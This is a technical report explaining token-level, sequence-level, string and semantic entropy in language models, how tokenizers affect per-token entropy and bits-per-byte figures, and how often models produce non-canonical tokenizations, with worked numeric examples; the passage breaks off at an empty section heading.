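# Token-level, sequence-level and semantic entropy in language models

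## What does the entropy of a language model's output measure?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and a sampling procedure draws one of them, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how unpredictable the draw is. It is zero when the output is always the same, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outputs. Researchers use it to judge when a model's answer is uncertain and to track whether training is narrowing the range of outputs a model produces.

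A language model's "output" can mean a single token (a small piece of text), a sequence of tokens, the text that the sequence spells, or the meaning of that text. Each of these has its own probability distribution and so its own entropy, and one entropy can rise while another falls. Taricco's review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that entropies over actions, whole courses of behaviour and tokens are mathematically related but not interchangeable.

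### Tokens, entropy and divergence

A token is one item of a model's fixed vocabulary, usually a piece of a word. A tokenizer is the software that turns text into tokens and tokens back into text. At each step the model takes the prompt and the tokens so far, and computes a probability for every item in the vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. The sampler picks one token and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a special end token. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the probability of the complete token sequence y is a product:

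p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Sampling settings change these probabilities. Temperature, for example, sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution. An entropy value therefore applies only to a particular model, prompt and group of settings.

The Shannon entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i),

where the sum runs over all outcomes i. The quantity −log p(i) is the surprise of outcome i, which is large for rare outcomes and zero for certain ones, so entropy is the average surprise. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, and natural logarithms give nats (1 nat is about 1.443 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Among K outcomes the entropy is highest, at log K, when all are equally likely, so the next-token distribution of a model with 100,000 vocabulary items can never exceed about 16.6 bits. Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives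 an effective number of outcomes: 3 bits is as much spread as an even choice among eight.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)].

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when the outcomes come from p. As Taricco notes, it is never negative, it is zero only when p and q are equal, and it is asymmetric. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p‖q) is 0.531 bits, while KL(q‖p) is 0.737 bits.

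Much of the interest in these quantities comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. A reward function scores the rollouts, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Diversity*). Each rollout is therefore judged only against the others in its group.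 Trainers may add an entropy bonus, which rewards higher entropy, or a KL penalty, which penalises divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the model that training started from.

### Four entropies for one prompt

Per-token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position, given the particular tokens that came before. Researchers often average it over positions. Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete token sequences. String entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete strings, where a string is the text formed by joining the tokens. It differs from sequence entropy because different token sequences can spell the same string. For example, a vocabulary that contains "Paris" as one token may also contain "Par" and "is". The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

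Semantic entropy groups strings into meaning classes, sets of strings that mean the same thing under some stated rule. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the measure for language models in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They argued that a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters to the person asking. The probability of a meaning class is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over classes.

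Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France, and the model has only these possible responses:

| Token sequence | String | Meaning class | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Paris | 0.38 |
| Par + is | Paris | Paris | 0.02 |
| It + 's + Paris | It's Paris | Paris | 0.30 |
| The + capital + is + Paris | The capital is Paris | Paris | 0.20 |
| Lyon | Lyon | Lyon | 0.10 |

The five token sequences have probabilities 0.38, 0.02, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a sequence entropy of 1.961 bits. The two tokenizations of "Paris" merge into one string with probability 0.4, which lowers the entropy to 1.846 bits. Three of the four strings name the same city, so the meaning classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.469 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of outcomes, which is about 3.9 for token sequences and 1.4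 for meanings.

### From single tokens to whole sequences

Per-token entropy seems a very local thing, yet it determines sequence entropy exactly. The derivation starts from the product formula above. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the surprise of a whole response is the sum of the surprises of its tokens:

−log p(y | x) = Σₜ −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Now average both sides over all the responses the model could give. The left side becomes the sequence entropy. On the right, fix some beginning of a response and average the surprise of the next token over everything that could come next. That average is, by definition, the per-token entropy at that point. What remains is an average over the possible beginnings. Write Hₜ for the per-token entropy at position t and N for the length of the response, counting the end token. The result is the chain rule:

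sequence entropy = expected value of (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N).

The rule holds even when responses differ in length. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, prove it by padding every response to a common maximum length. The padding tokens are certain once a response has ended, so they add no entropy. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat the length as a random variable and reach the same equality.

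In the Paris example, only the first token is random. The model draws it from "Paris", "Par", "It", "The" and "Lyon", with an entropy of 1.961 bits, and each later token is certain given the ones before it. The token entropies therefore add up to 1.961 bits for every response. Usually the sum varies between responses. If a model picks "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, stops after "Yes", and makes ten more even two-way choices after "No", the sum is 1 bit for a "Yes" response and 11 bits for a "No" response. The sequence entropy is the average of the two, 6 bits. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) draws this distinction between the entropy of the decisions along one generated sequence and the entropy of the whole sampling tree.

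The chain rule also gives a practical way to estimate the entropy of token sequences. A real model can produce too many sequences to list, but anyone with access to its next-token distributions can sample some responses, add up the per-token entropies along each, and average the sums. This method doesn't work for string entropy or semantic entropy, because the model never computes a distribution over strings or meanings. Researchers usually estimate semantic entropy by sampling answers and clustering them by meaning.

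### From sequences to meanings

Sequence, string and semantic entropy fit together in a second identity. Let Y be the token sequence, S the string and M the meaning class. Y fixes S, because joining the tokens can give only one text, and S fixes M, provided that every string belongs to exactly one meaning class. So knowing Y is the same as knowing all three, and H(Y) equals the joint entropy H(Y, S, M). The general chain rule for entropy lets one reveal the three in any order. Revealing the meaning first, then the wording, then the tokens gives

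H(Y) = H(M) + H(S | M) + H(Y | S).

Sequence entropy is the sum of semantic entropy, the entropy of wording given meaning, and the entropy of tokenization given wording. A conditional entropy is a weighted average. For example, H(S | M) is the average entropy of the wording within each meaning class, weighted by the probability of the class.

For the capital of France, the first term is 0.469 bits. Within the class "Paris", the three strings have relative probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, with an entropy of 1.530 bits. The class has probability 0.9 and "Lyon" has only one wording, so the second term is 0.9 × 1.530 = 1.377 bits. The two tokenizations of the string "Paris" have relative probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.286 bits. Multiplying this by the string's probability of 0.4 gives a third term of 0.115 bits. The three terms add up to a sequence entropy of 1.961 bits,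 roughly 70% of which comes from the choice of words.

None of the terms can be negative, so semantic entropy never exceeds string entropy, and string entropy never exceeds sequence entropy. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (Niu and Zhang, 2024) states the same inequality for any source of messages whose symbols can be grouped into sets of synonyms. In one of its examples, four symbols with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 carry 1.971 bits, and merging them into two pairs leaves 0.971 bits. The identity fails if a string is ambiguous between two meanings, because the string then doesn't determine the meaning.

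The inequality gives only an upper limit, and semantic entropy can be far below it. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer the same question about France. Both give three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so both have an ordinary entropy of 0.94 nats. In one model the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", and the semantic entropy is also 0.94 nats. In the other they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", and the semantic entropy is only 0.33 nats.

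The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose training makes the model in the Paris example answer in a single token, "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half. Sequence entropy falls from 1.961 bits to 1 bit, while semantic entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. Someone who tracked only sequence entropy would wrongly conclude that the model had become more certain of the answer.

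### Three uses of "sequence-level entropy"

Researchers use "sequence-level entropy" and close variants of the term for three different quantities.

Sequence entropy can mean the entropy of the whole distribution over token sequences. Fu and colleagues use the term this way, which is also its meaning in this report.

"Sequence entropy" can also mean the average of the per-token entropies along one response. In *GTPO and GRPO-S*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) present GRPO-S, a training method that adjusts each rollout's reward according to this average. They label the average "sequence entropy" in their algorithm listing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) defines "sequence-level entropy" the same way, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) calls the average the "total entropy" of the response.

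The third is length-normalised log-probability, which is the surprise of the one sampled response divided by its number of tokens. It uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, whereas per-token entropy uses the whole next-token distribution at each position. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses a sequence-level score of this type, but a second model supplies the probabilities.

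The Paris example shows how far apart they are. Its sequence entropy is 1.961 bits, one number for the whole distribution. The other two quantities take a different value for each response:

| Response | Tokens, with end token | Average per-token entropy (bits) | Surprise per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (one token) | 2 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Paris (two tokens) | 3 | 0.65 | 1.88 |
| It's Paris | 4 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
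| The capital is Paris | 5 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0.98 | 1.66 |

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, show that if every response has N tokens, average per-token entropy and surprise per token both have an expected value of exactly the sequence entropy divided by N. They also prove that the two measures converge on each other along one very long response, but they need not converge on the sequence entropy divided by N. For example, if the first token commits a model with equal chances to either a dull text at 0.2 bits per token or a lively one at 1 bit, both measures will be about 0.2 or about 1 for any long response, while the sequence entropy per token is about 0.6. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) treats surprise per token as roughly equal to sequence entropy per token for long outputs,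 but bases this on experimental evidence about how models behave.

When responses vary in length, even the expected values differ. Averaged over the responses in the table, with each weighted by its probability, per-token entropy is 0.71 bits and surprise per token is 0.69. Dividing the sequence entropy by the expected length of 3.22 tokens gives 0.61. The 0.71 figure is higher than the 0.61 figure because it doesn't adjust a response's weight for its length, so each token in a short response counts for more than it would if all tokens were weighted equally, as they are in the 0.61 figure. Cheng and colleagues define a measure of each kind, and suggest the token-weighted one for structured tasks such as mathematics and the response-weighted one for open-ended tasks such as stories.

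The length of a response is random too, so it contributes to sequence entropy. Cheng and colleagues split the total into uncertainty about length and uncertainty about content once the length is known. In the Paris example, uncertainty about length accounts for 1.607 of the 1.961 bits. Dividing the total by length discards its scale. If two models both average 0.5 bits per token, but one writes 20 tokens and the other 2,000, the first has about 10 bits of sequence entropy, equivalent to about a thousand equally likely responses, and the second has about 1,000 bits. Kuhn and colleagues read the division as an assumption that uncertainty does not depend on the length of the answer, which is only sometimes roughly true.

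Padding alone can lower the average per-token entropy. If the model in the example began every response with the same 20-token preamble, its sequence entropy would stay at 1.961 bits and its semantic entropy at 0.469, but the average for the "Lyon" response would fall from 0.98 bits to 0.09. Wang and colleagues monitor the average during training because it is less sensitive to response length than the sum, but they note that when lengths vary, the average is not in general the entropy of the whole response.

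## How does the choice of tokenizer change the figure?

Changing the tokenizer can change the average per-token entropy of ordinary text, even though the text is no more predictable than before. One tokenizer may split a paragraph into 100 tokens and another into 130, and any per-token figure changes with the count.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Many current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, trace it from a 1994 data-compression algorithm to machine translation in 2016 and then to language models. The usual version starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text (an unaccented English letter takes one byte). The algorithm counts how often each pair of vocabulary items occurs side by side in a large corpus. It adds the most frequent pair to the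 vocabulary as a new item, replaces that pair with the new item throughout the corpus, and counts again. After m of these merges, the vocabulary has 256 + m items.

If a corpus contains only the words "banana" and "bandana", the most common pair is "a" followed by "n", which occurs four times, so "an" becomes a token. Now "b" + "an" and "an" + "a" each occur twice, and merging them in that order produces "ban" and then "ana". This reduces "banana" from six tokens to two and "bandana" from seven to three. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. This gives each text one canonical tokenization, even though several token sequences can spell it.

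The designer chooses the vocabulary size by deciding when to stop merging. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000. Most designers first split text into words, numbers and punctuation, and allow merges only inside those pieces. SuperBPE, a newer variant, drops that restriction once the vocabulary is large enough, so one token can cover several words.

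### The total does not depend on the tokenizer

Take any source of complete texts, in which each text b has a probability P(b), and feed its texts to a tokenizer. If the tokenizer is deterministic, each text becomes exactly one token sequence. If it is also reversible, no two texts become the same sequence. Texts and sequences therefore pair off one to one, and a sequence turns up exactly when its text does, so it has the same probability P(b). The entropy formula uses only the list of probabilities and ignores what the outcomes are. The list for the token sequences is the list for the texts, so the two entropies are equal. The same argument works for a second tokenizer, and so

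H(tokens under the first) = H(texts) = H(tokens under the second).

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this for any source with finite entropy in *Byte Language Models*. They also point out that the surprise of each text, as well as the average, stays the same.

The result assumes a fixed distribution over texts, which limits how well it applies to real models. Two models trained with different tokenizers will usually learn somewhat different distributions, so their entropies can differ. Even when the distribution over texts is fixed, a reversible tokenizer preserves only string entropy. A model can sample the same string as different token sequences, so the entropy of its token sequences also includes the entropy of tokenization given the string.

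### The figure per token does

Suppose a model writes a random two-digit number, with all 100 values from 00 to 99 equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. A tokenizer with a token for every two-digit number puts all 6.64 bits at one position. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits puts 3.32 bits at each of two positions. The total is the same, but the average per token halves (leaving out the end token), and so does the maximum.

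The maximum token-level entropy also depends on vocabulary size. It is log V for a vocabulary of V tokens, which gives 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens and 12.2 nats for 200,000.

How much do tokenizers differ in practice? Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted characters per token for four models on nine collections of English text. Four of the nine give a fair idea of the range:

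| Text | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | DCLM 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg poetry | 3.93 | 3.92 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| English Wikipedia | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.54 | 4.46 |
| BBC news | 4.73 | 4.75 | 4.55 | 4.67 |
| C4 web text | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.65 | 4.72 |

On web text, the tokenizers' longest and shortest average token lengths are only 3% apart, so the correction is small for English prose and recent tokenizers. The kind of text matters more, since OLMo's tokens are 22% longer on web text than on poetry.

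The choice of tokenizer changes the figure much more in some languages than in others. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a finding that the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in some languages as in others. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT models on eight languages. For Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, most of them produced several times more tokens per character than a multilingual tokenizer, though the newest came much closer.

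Wang, Luo and colleagues compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one that reads single bytes and one with 49,152 tokens averaging 4.56 bytes each. They measured surprise across a fixed text, in bits per byte. For the byte model, 56.6% of the text had a surprise below 0.1 bits per byte and 7.43% had a surprise above 4. For the token model, the shares were 16.3% and 2.35%. The start of a word is often hard to guess and the rest is easy, and a multi-byte token averages the two together. When the researchers averaged the byte model's figures over the spans of the token model's tokens, most of the difference between the models disappeared.

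The amount of text used to build a tokenizer affects entropy even when the vocabulary size is fixed. Erdogan and colleagues built English BPE tokenizers of 16,000 tokens from between a thousand and a hundred million characters of text. As the amount of text increased, the entropy of token frequencies, ignoring context, rose from about 7 bits to 10.5, while the entropy of a token given the previous three or four fell from about 1 bit to nearly zero. Some of that fall is probably an artefact of counting, since most runs of four tokens occur only once in a 10-million-character test set, and the token after a context that occurs once looks perfectly predictable. Still, the two measures move in opposite directions, so "the entropy of the tokens" is ambiguous unless the context is specified.

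### Text that someone else wrote

The usual correction for token length is bits per byte, which researchers nearly always compute on existing text. Computed this way, it measures cross-entropy, the model's average surprise on text from some other source. If the text comes from p and the model predicts q, the cross-entropy is H(p) + KL(p‖q), which does not include the model's own entropy, H(q). For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 1.737 bits, while H(q) is 0.469 bits.

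Scheibner and colleagues measured average next-token entropy and average surprise on the same human-written text. With long contexts, the two agreed closely for three of the four models. For Qwen3 8B, the entropy was systematically lower than the surprise, although its surprise was in line with the other models', so inferring its entropy from its loss would give too high a figure. These entropies measure a model's uncertainty while it reads human text. During reinforcement learning, the model continues its own rollouts, which can be much more predictable to it.

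### Bits per byte and its limits

Bits per byte divides the total surprise of a text by its length in bytes:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

A model with a loss of 3 bits per token and an average of 4.5 bytes per token has a loss of 0.67 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 2.8 bits per token and an average of 4 bytes per token has a loss of 0.70 bits per byte, so it is the worse of the two despite its lower loss per token. Entropy can be converted the same way, by summing the per-token entropies along the model's own responses and dividing by the number of bytes in those responses.

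Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this on models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability, 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. Such a model has a loss of log V per token on any text. A larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but raises the loss on each token, and the two effects don't cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed the score on English web text for every BPE vocabulary size from 256 to about a million tokens. The score was lowest at 24,114 tokens, with 3.24 bits per byte, and rose to 3.93 at the largest size. The best size was 8,271 for code, 117,360 for Russian and 504 for Hindi. For Chinese, the score was still falling slowly at the largest size.

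This doesn't contradict the invariance result, because the untrained models have different distributions over texts. BPE gives common English strings their own tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random favours common English text even before the model is trained.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can remove the head start, so that untrained models tie, while also meeting two other conditions. The first is that, with the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution gets the best expected score. The second is that two models that give every text the same probability score the same, even if their tokenizers split the text differently.

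The proof is short. Let U and W be untrained models with different tokenizers and different predictions, and suppose the true distribution is the one that U predicts. Now build a model that uses U's tokenizer but copies W's predictions. U must beat the copy, because only the truth scores best. The copy must tie with W, because their predictions are the same. So U beats W, and the untrained models don't tie. (The formal version adjusts the untrained models so that their probabilities over texts of a given length add up to one, and assumes that some model can make the copy.)

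Untrained models with different tokenizers can score differently in bits per byte. Equal scores for untrained models seem the right property to give up if the question is how many bits a model and its tokenizer need to encode a text. Subtracting the score of an untrained model with the same tokenizer restores this property, but then two models with identical predictions can score differently, which is hard to accept in a measure of uncertainty about text.

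### Where tokenizer differences fall

A lower score in bits per byte need not mean better answers, and Schaeffer and Koyejo explain why by splitting the surprise of a correct answer into three terms. For a multiple-choice question, the format term is the surprise that the response is any of the options. The decision term is the surprise that it is the correct option, given that it is one of them. The rendering term is the surprise of the exact wording, given the option. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of giving one of the options in any wording, a 0.8 chance of choosing the correct option, Paris, if it does, and a 0.5 chance of then writing exactly "Paris". The answer has probability 0.2, so its surprise is 2.32 bits, with 1 bit from format, 0.32 from decision and 1 from rendering. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the probabilities behind the decision term.

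For an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, correct answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, have an average surprisal of about 135 bits. About 95.5 of those bits come from the format and 40 from the decision. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million tokens adds 27.8 bits, 20 of them from the format, while accuracy stays at chance.

The pattern also holds after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 released models, from two sets in which the tokenizer varies, on four benchmarks and with two ways of presenting the options, giving sixteen comparisons. In each, they estimated how much the decision term changes per unit difference in bits per byte between tokenizers. Every estimate was below 0.5, and those for full-text answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.46. Most of the difference between tokenizers was in the format term.

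"Format" in this experiment is better read as everything except the choice among the options, including wording. Each option counts as a single string, so the rendering term is zero and a correct paraphrase falls outside the options. A model that prefers to say "It's Paris" therefore gets a higher surprise under format. The finding concerns the surprise of given answers, so it doesn't show directly how semantic entropy varies with the tokenizer, but it does suggest that much of a gap between two tokenizers can be unrelated to what the models would answer.

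Tomasz Limisiewicz objected that bits per byte should be measured on text held out from the training data, where it gives a good early signal of performance. In one of the two sets, lower bits per byte on such text did go with higher scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems (rank correlation −0.65). But Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the direction of the correlation depends on the text. On multilingual text, higher bits per byte went with better scores on a grammar test and a coding test. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, compared 159 models across nine languages and found no measure of the tokenizer alone, including entropy measures, that consistently predicted performance.

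### Thresholds and coefficients in training

RLVR researchers monitor policy entropy for signs of collapse. They usually define it as average per-token entropy, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) does. Its value therefore depends on the tokenizer, as does any setting that a trainer tunes against it.

A rule that treats positions above 5 bits as uncertain flags the random two-digit number from the earlier example when it is one token, but not when it is split into two. If the trainer adds a bonus of β times the average per-token entropy, the bonus is 6.64β with one token and 3.32β with two, although the distribution over texts is the same. Summing entropy over the response instead of averaging it removes this difference, but the bonus still favours an even spread over the vocabulary, which produces different texts for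 different vocabularies.

Some researchers divide per-token entropy by log V. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) does this so that one coefficient will have a comparable meaning across vocabulary sizes, and *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) adjusts its bonus to hold the normalised entropy near a target. The division gives every vocabulary the same maximum but ignores the number of tokens per text, so it can overcorrect. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's English figures, the number of tokens per byte falls by only 12% between a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens and one of about a million. A fixed distribution over similar texts would therefore have about 13% more entropy per token with the larger vocabulary, but after division by log V its figure would be 18% lower than the smaller vocabulary's.

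A threshold may carry over fairly well between similar tokenizers. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) used a threshold of about 0.325 nats for six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on mathematical reasoning, and classed between 75.5% and 84.3% of each model's tokens as deterministic. This is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the two families' nearly equal token lengths on English. Another language or a byte-level model would be a much harder test. It is safer to compare token entropies only between models that share a tokenizer, as *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) does with two Qwen models.

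The nearest direct experiment is in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026). Dong and Qin computed a training update for a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, using a batch of rollouts. They then split some of the tokens into two smaller ones, leaving the text and rewards unchanged, and computed the update again. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch did. Splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. The shifts also tended to point the same way from batch to batch, so they could accumulate over training.

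It is less clear whether they change the result of training. On GSM8K, models trained on the original tokens ended with higher accuracy than models trained with a tenth of the tokens split in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. Dong and Qin did not vary an entropy threshold or a bonus coefficient, so the case for retuning those under a new tokenizer still rests on the arithmetic.

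## What follows from one text having many token sequences?

In the Paris example, the string "Paris" had two tokenizations, and the rarer one had 5% of the string's probability. Real vocabularies allow far more than two tokenizations. How the string's probability is spread over them determines the entropy of tokenization given wording, which is the part of sequence entropy that isn't visible in the text.

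### Counting the tokenizations

Byte-pair encoding keeps short tokens in the vocabulary after merging them into longer ones, so shorter tokens can usually spell out a long token too. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab", which can spell "cab" in four ways.

Tokenization choices multiply across a text, so if each of 100 words has two tokenizations, the whole text has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their paper's abstract. A computer can count tokenizations quickly by working through the text from left to right. At each position, it considers every token that could end there and adds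 up the number of ways to tokenize the text before each one.

The encoder always produces the canonical tokenization, so the training text normally contains no other. But a language model gives every vocabulary item a probability above zero at every step, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. Non-canonical sequences therefore get some probability as well, and the sum that gives a string's probability has to include them:

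p(s | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every token sequence y that spells s.

Suppose a model starts its response with "cab" with probability 0.2, "ca" with 0.05 and "c" with 0.05. After "ca", the token "b" has probability 0.5. After "c", "ab" has 0.1 and "a" has 0.3, and after "c" and "a", "b" has 0.6. Leaving out the end token, the four tokenizations are:

| Tokenization | Probability | Share of the string |
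|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.200 | 83.7% |
| ca + b | 0.025 | 10.5% |
| c + ab | 0.005 | 2.1% |
| c + a + b | 0.009 | 3.8% |

The string has probability 0.239. Researchers usually score only the canonical sequence, which would give 0.2.

### Why the sum is hard to compute

The token sequences that spell a text are easy to count by working from left to right, because the number of ways to finish the text from a given position doesn't depend on how the earlier part was tokenized. The same method can't be used to add up their probabilities under a modern language model, because the next-token distribution depends on every earlier token. It does work for a model that looks only at the previous token.

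Geh and colleagues prove that no fast, exact method works for every model, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. They do this by converting a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a tokenization problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The converted problem uses a text with one "abc" for each variable, followed by one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary is "a", "bc", "ab", "c" and "d", so each "abc" splits either as a + bc, meaning true, or as ab + c, meaning false. The model gives each "d" a probability of 0.9 if the earlier splits satisfy its clause and a low probability if they don't. A tokenization's probability then exceeds a certain threshold exactly when the tokenization encodes a solution.

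Deciding whether any tokenization of a text exceeds a given probability is NP-complete. Checking a proposed tokenization is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. Adding up the probabilities of all the tokenizations is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Both theorems concern the worst case, and the proof uses a model built for the purpose. On ordinary text, one tokenization may have so much of the probability that the rest add little to the total.

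To find out whether it does, researchers estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw tokenizations from a distribution q that is easier to sample from and average the ratio p(y)/q(y), whose expected value is the string's probability. Geh and colleagues use a q that follows the model but, at each step, discards the tokens that don't match the text and rescales the rest. In the example, "cab", "ca" and "c" have a total probability of 0.3 at the first step, so q picks "cab" two thirds of the time, with a ratio of 0.2 ÷ ⅔ = 0.3. The other three tokenizations have ratios of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.072, and q picks them with probabilities 1/6, 1/24 and 1/8. The average weighted by these probabilities is 0.239, which equals the string's probability.

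Chirkova and colleagues choose q more carefully. They split the text into blocks, roughly words, use the model to score up to 128 tokenizations of each block, and draw one per block with probability proportional to its score. A poor q can miss the tokenization that matters most. When an estimate by Geh and colleagues was far from the canonical probability, the sample contained no canonical tokenization.

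### How much probability is off the canonical form

The measurements from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest because they used small, old models. Chirkova and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM on sixteen combinations of model and text. In most, counting every tokenization of a text improved the log-likelihood by about 0.5% or less. The largest improvement was 2%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. BLOOM's largest was 1.3%, on Twitter posts, and its improvement on Basque was almost as large. Rare words seem to account for much of the improvement. On Wikipedia, 90% of blocks had a better than 99.9% chance of being tokenized in their canonical form, but words like "temnospondyls" had less than a 50% chance.

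A half-percent difference in log-likelihood can mean a large difference in probability. On Wikipedia, the gap between GPT-2's log-likelihood for a text and for its canonical token sequence was 0.005 bits per character. Over 1,000 characters that makes 5 bits, so the canonical sequence would typically have only about 1/32 of the text's probability. The canonical tokenization is the most probable one for nearly every word, but a text of that length probably contains a rare word for which it isn't.

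Geh and colleagues found individual strings for which Google's Gemma 2B gives the canonical tokenization less probability than another one. The canonical form of "Hypnopaturist", Hyp + nop + atu + rist, has 0.0004 of the string's probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist has 0.9948. For "tongueless", the canonical form has 0.474 and tongue + less has 0.518.

The canonical share is a poor guide to entropy. "Hypnopaturist" has 13 letters and so at most 4,096 tokenizations, and one non-canonical tokenization has nearly all the probability. Even if the rest were spread evenly over the others, the entropy would be only about 0.11 bits. "Tongueless" has a canonical share a thousand times larger, yet its entropy is higher, at just over 1 bit.

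Estimates in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) imply that 35% to 57% of complete samples are canonical for three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, sampled without a prompt. So roughly half of the samples contain a non-canonical stretch.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured the share of non-canonical responses to specific tasks, at a temperature of 1:

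| Task | Output language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | English | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Spell checking | English | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Translation | German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Maths problems | German | 22% | 29% |
| Translation | Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

Larger commercial models are affected too. For at least 7% of prompts in Turkish and in Swahili, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini produced the same text twice with different numbers of tokens. Customers pay by the token, so they would pay different prices for identical answers.

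A response's length, as well as its language, affects how likely it is to be non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues prove that under byte-pair encoding and two other common types of tokenizer, a sequence that has become non-canonical stays that way, whatever tokens follow. If each token had a 0.1% chance of turning a canonical sequence non-canonical, about 63% of 1,000-token responses would be non-canonical.

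Real departures are less independent than that. In longer German translations by GPT-4o mini, in 88% of cases where a word first appeared in a non-canonical form, every later occurrence repeated that form. These repeats add little entropy because the first occurrence makes them predictable.

### Summing over tokenizations, or allowing only one

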